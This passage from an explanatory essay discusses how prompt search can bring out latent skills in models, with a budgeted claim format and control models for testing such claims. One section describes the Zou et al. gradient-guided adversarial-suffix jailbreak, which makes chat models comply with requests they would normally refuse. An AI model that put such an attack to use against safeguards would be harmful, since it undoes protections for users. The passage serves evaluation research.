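Tripling the number of calls raises the chance of success from almost zero to almost one. But voting works only if the correct move is the model's most common answer in every position. If a wrong move is the most common answer in some position, more votes make that mistake more likely.

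The run is impressive evidence of reliability but very little evidence of planning, because the prompt contained the whole method. GPT-4.1-mini can apply a stated rule to one position with few errors, and a program can turn this into a million correct moves. These experiments used models from 2025, so their results are best read as a minimum for what newer models can do.

### What it costs to find a prompt

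If a fraction f of all prompts work, someone who tries prompts at random needs 1/f tries on average to find one. For most skills that people care about, f is far too small for random search, so practical searches rely on feedback.

Attacks on chat models are a well-studied example. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched for apparently nonsensical strings that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Their method uses the model's weights to calculate which token changes look promising, tests a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. A common setting is 500 rounds of 512 candidates, or 256,000 prompts, for a 20-token string. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ such strings.

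A string like this carries at most 300 bits, but finding one takes a long search, which is much easier with access to the weights. Some of the strings also worked on models that the researchers hadn't used in the search.

Without good feedback, sensible-looking ideas can fail. Zhang and colleagues noticed that their trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, so they used fixed rules to make the base model write it too. One rule cut accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. Another, which forced "Wait" after an "Alright" opening, cut it to 0.26%. The fixed rules couldn't reproduce what the trained model had learned about when to write "Wait".

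A search can also succeed by accident. If a model answers 20 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, with fresh tosses for each prompt, and someone tries 1,000 prompts, there is a 72% chance that the best prompt gets at least 17 right. Its expected score on new questions is still 50%. Researchers therefore have to test the chosen prompt on questions they didn't use in the search.

### Skills that ordinary prompts do not reach

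A model's failure to show a skill under ordinary prompts is only weak evidence that it lacks the skill. Park, Okawa and colleagues observed this in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) by testing small image generators throughout training.

The models learned to draw circles from a code that specified colour and size. The training images included large red, large blue and small red circles, but no small blue ones. At various points in training, the team asked for a small blue circle in three ways:

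- with the ordinary code
- with an exaggerated code that asked for a stronger blue than any in training
- by adding or subtracting the directions for "blue" and "small" in the model's internal activity

With the ordinary code, some of the five runs succeeded after about 8,000 training steps and others never did. The other two methods worked in every run from about 6,000 steps, and none of the three worked before then. This counts against the idea that the two unusual methods supplied the skill themselves, since in that case they should have worked earlier too.

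Park and colleagues suggest that the model first learns to vary colour and size separately, and only later learns to connect this ability to the ordinary code. As evidence, they put the part of the fully trained model that processes the code into earlier versions. The model could then draw small blue circles from about the same point in training as it could with the unusual methods.

They found a similar gap with photographs of faces. After two million steps, a model still couldn't produce images of women with hats when prompted in the ordinary way, but changing its internal activity made it produce them from around 500,000 steps. The team acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simple, artificial images, and none from language models. Still, the experiments show that a skill can be hidden in a testable sense.

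### A claim with a budget

A testable claim that a skill is latent could take this form:

*Using search method S and at most budget B, people can find an input with which model M succeeds at rate r or higher on new tasks of type T. With the same method and budget, control model M₀ stays below r₀.*

The budget should count model calls, worked examples and hours of expert work. The claim must also include how many tries the model gets to achieve one success, who or what picks the final answer, and whether outside software corrects mistakes. Otherwise a pass@1,000 score or a voting program could make a weak model look reliable.

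For example, a developer might claim that 10,000 calls and 50 practice problems are enough to find a prompt that lets a model solve 40% of new AIME problems on its first try, while a copy with random weights stays below 1%. If a fair search by the stated method falls short, the claim is false. Such a claim also quantifies how programmable the model is.

The choice of control depends on which other explanation the researcher wants to exclude:

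| Control | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| A program that guesses in the right format | The answers are easy to get by luck |
| The same network with random weights | The prompt or the search supplied the skill |
| The same model earlier in training | The method of bringing out the skill supplied it |
| The developer's previous model | The skill is not new to this model |

The interpreter argument does not count against such a claim, because the claim requires a search with a fixed budget to find the program. If the search succeeds just as easily with the control, the trained weights do not explain its success.

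A failed search refutes only the claim that the method used can find the capability within that budget. Someone with ten times as much money might succeed, and so might someone with a better method, as the faster version of Karan and Du's sampler suggests. Developers who use a failed search as evidence that a model is safe should therefore search with a larger budget than they expect an attacker to have.
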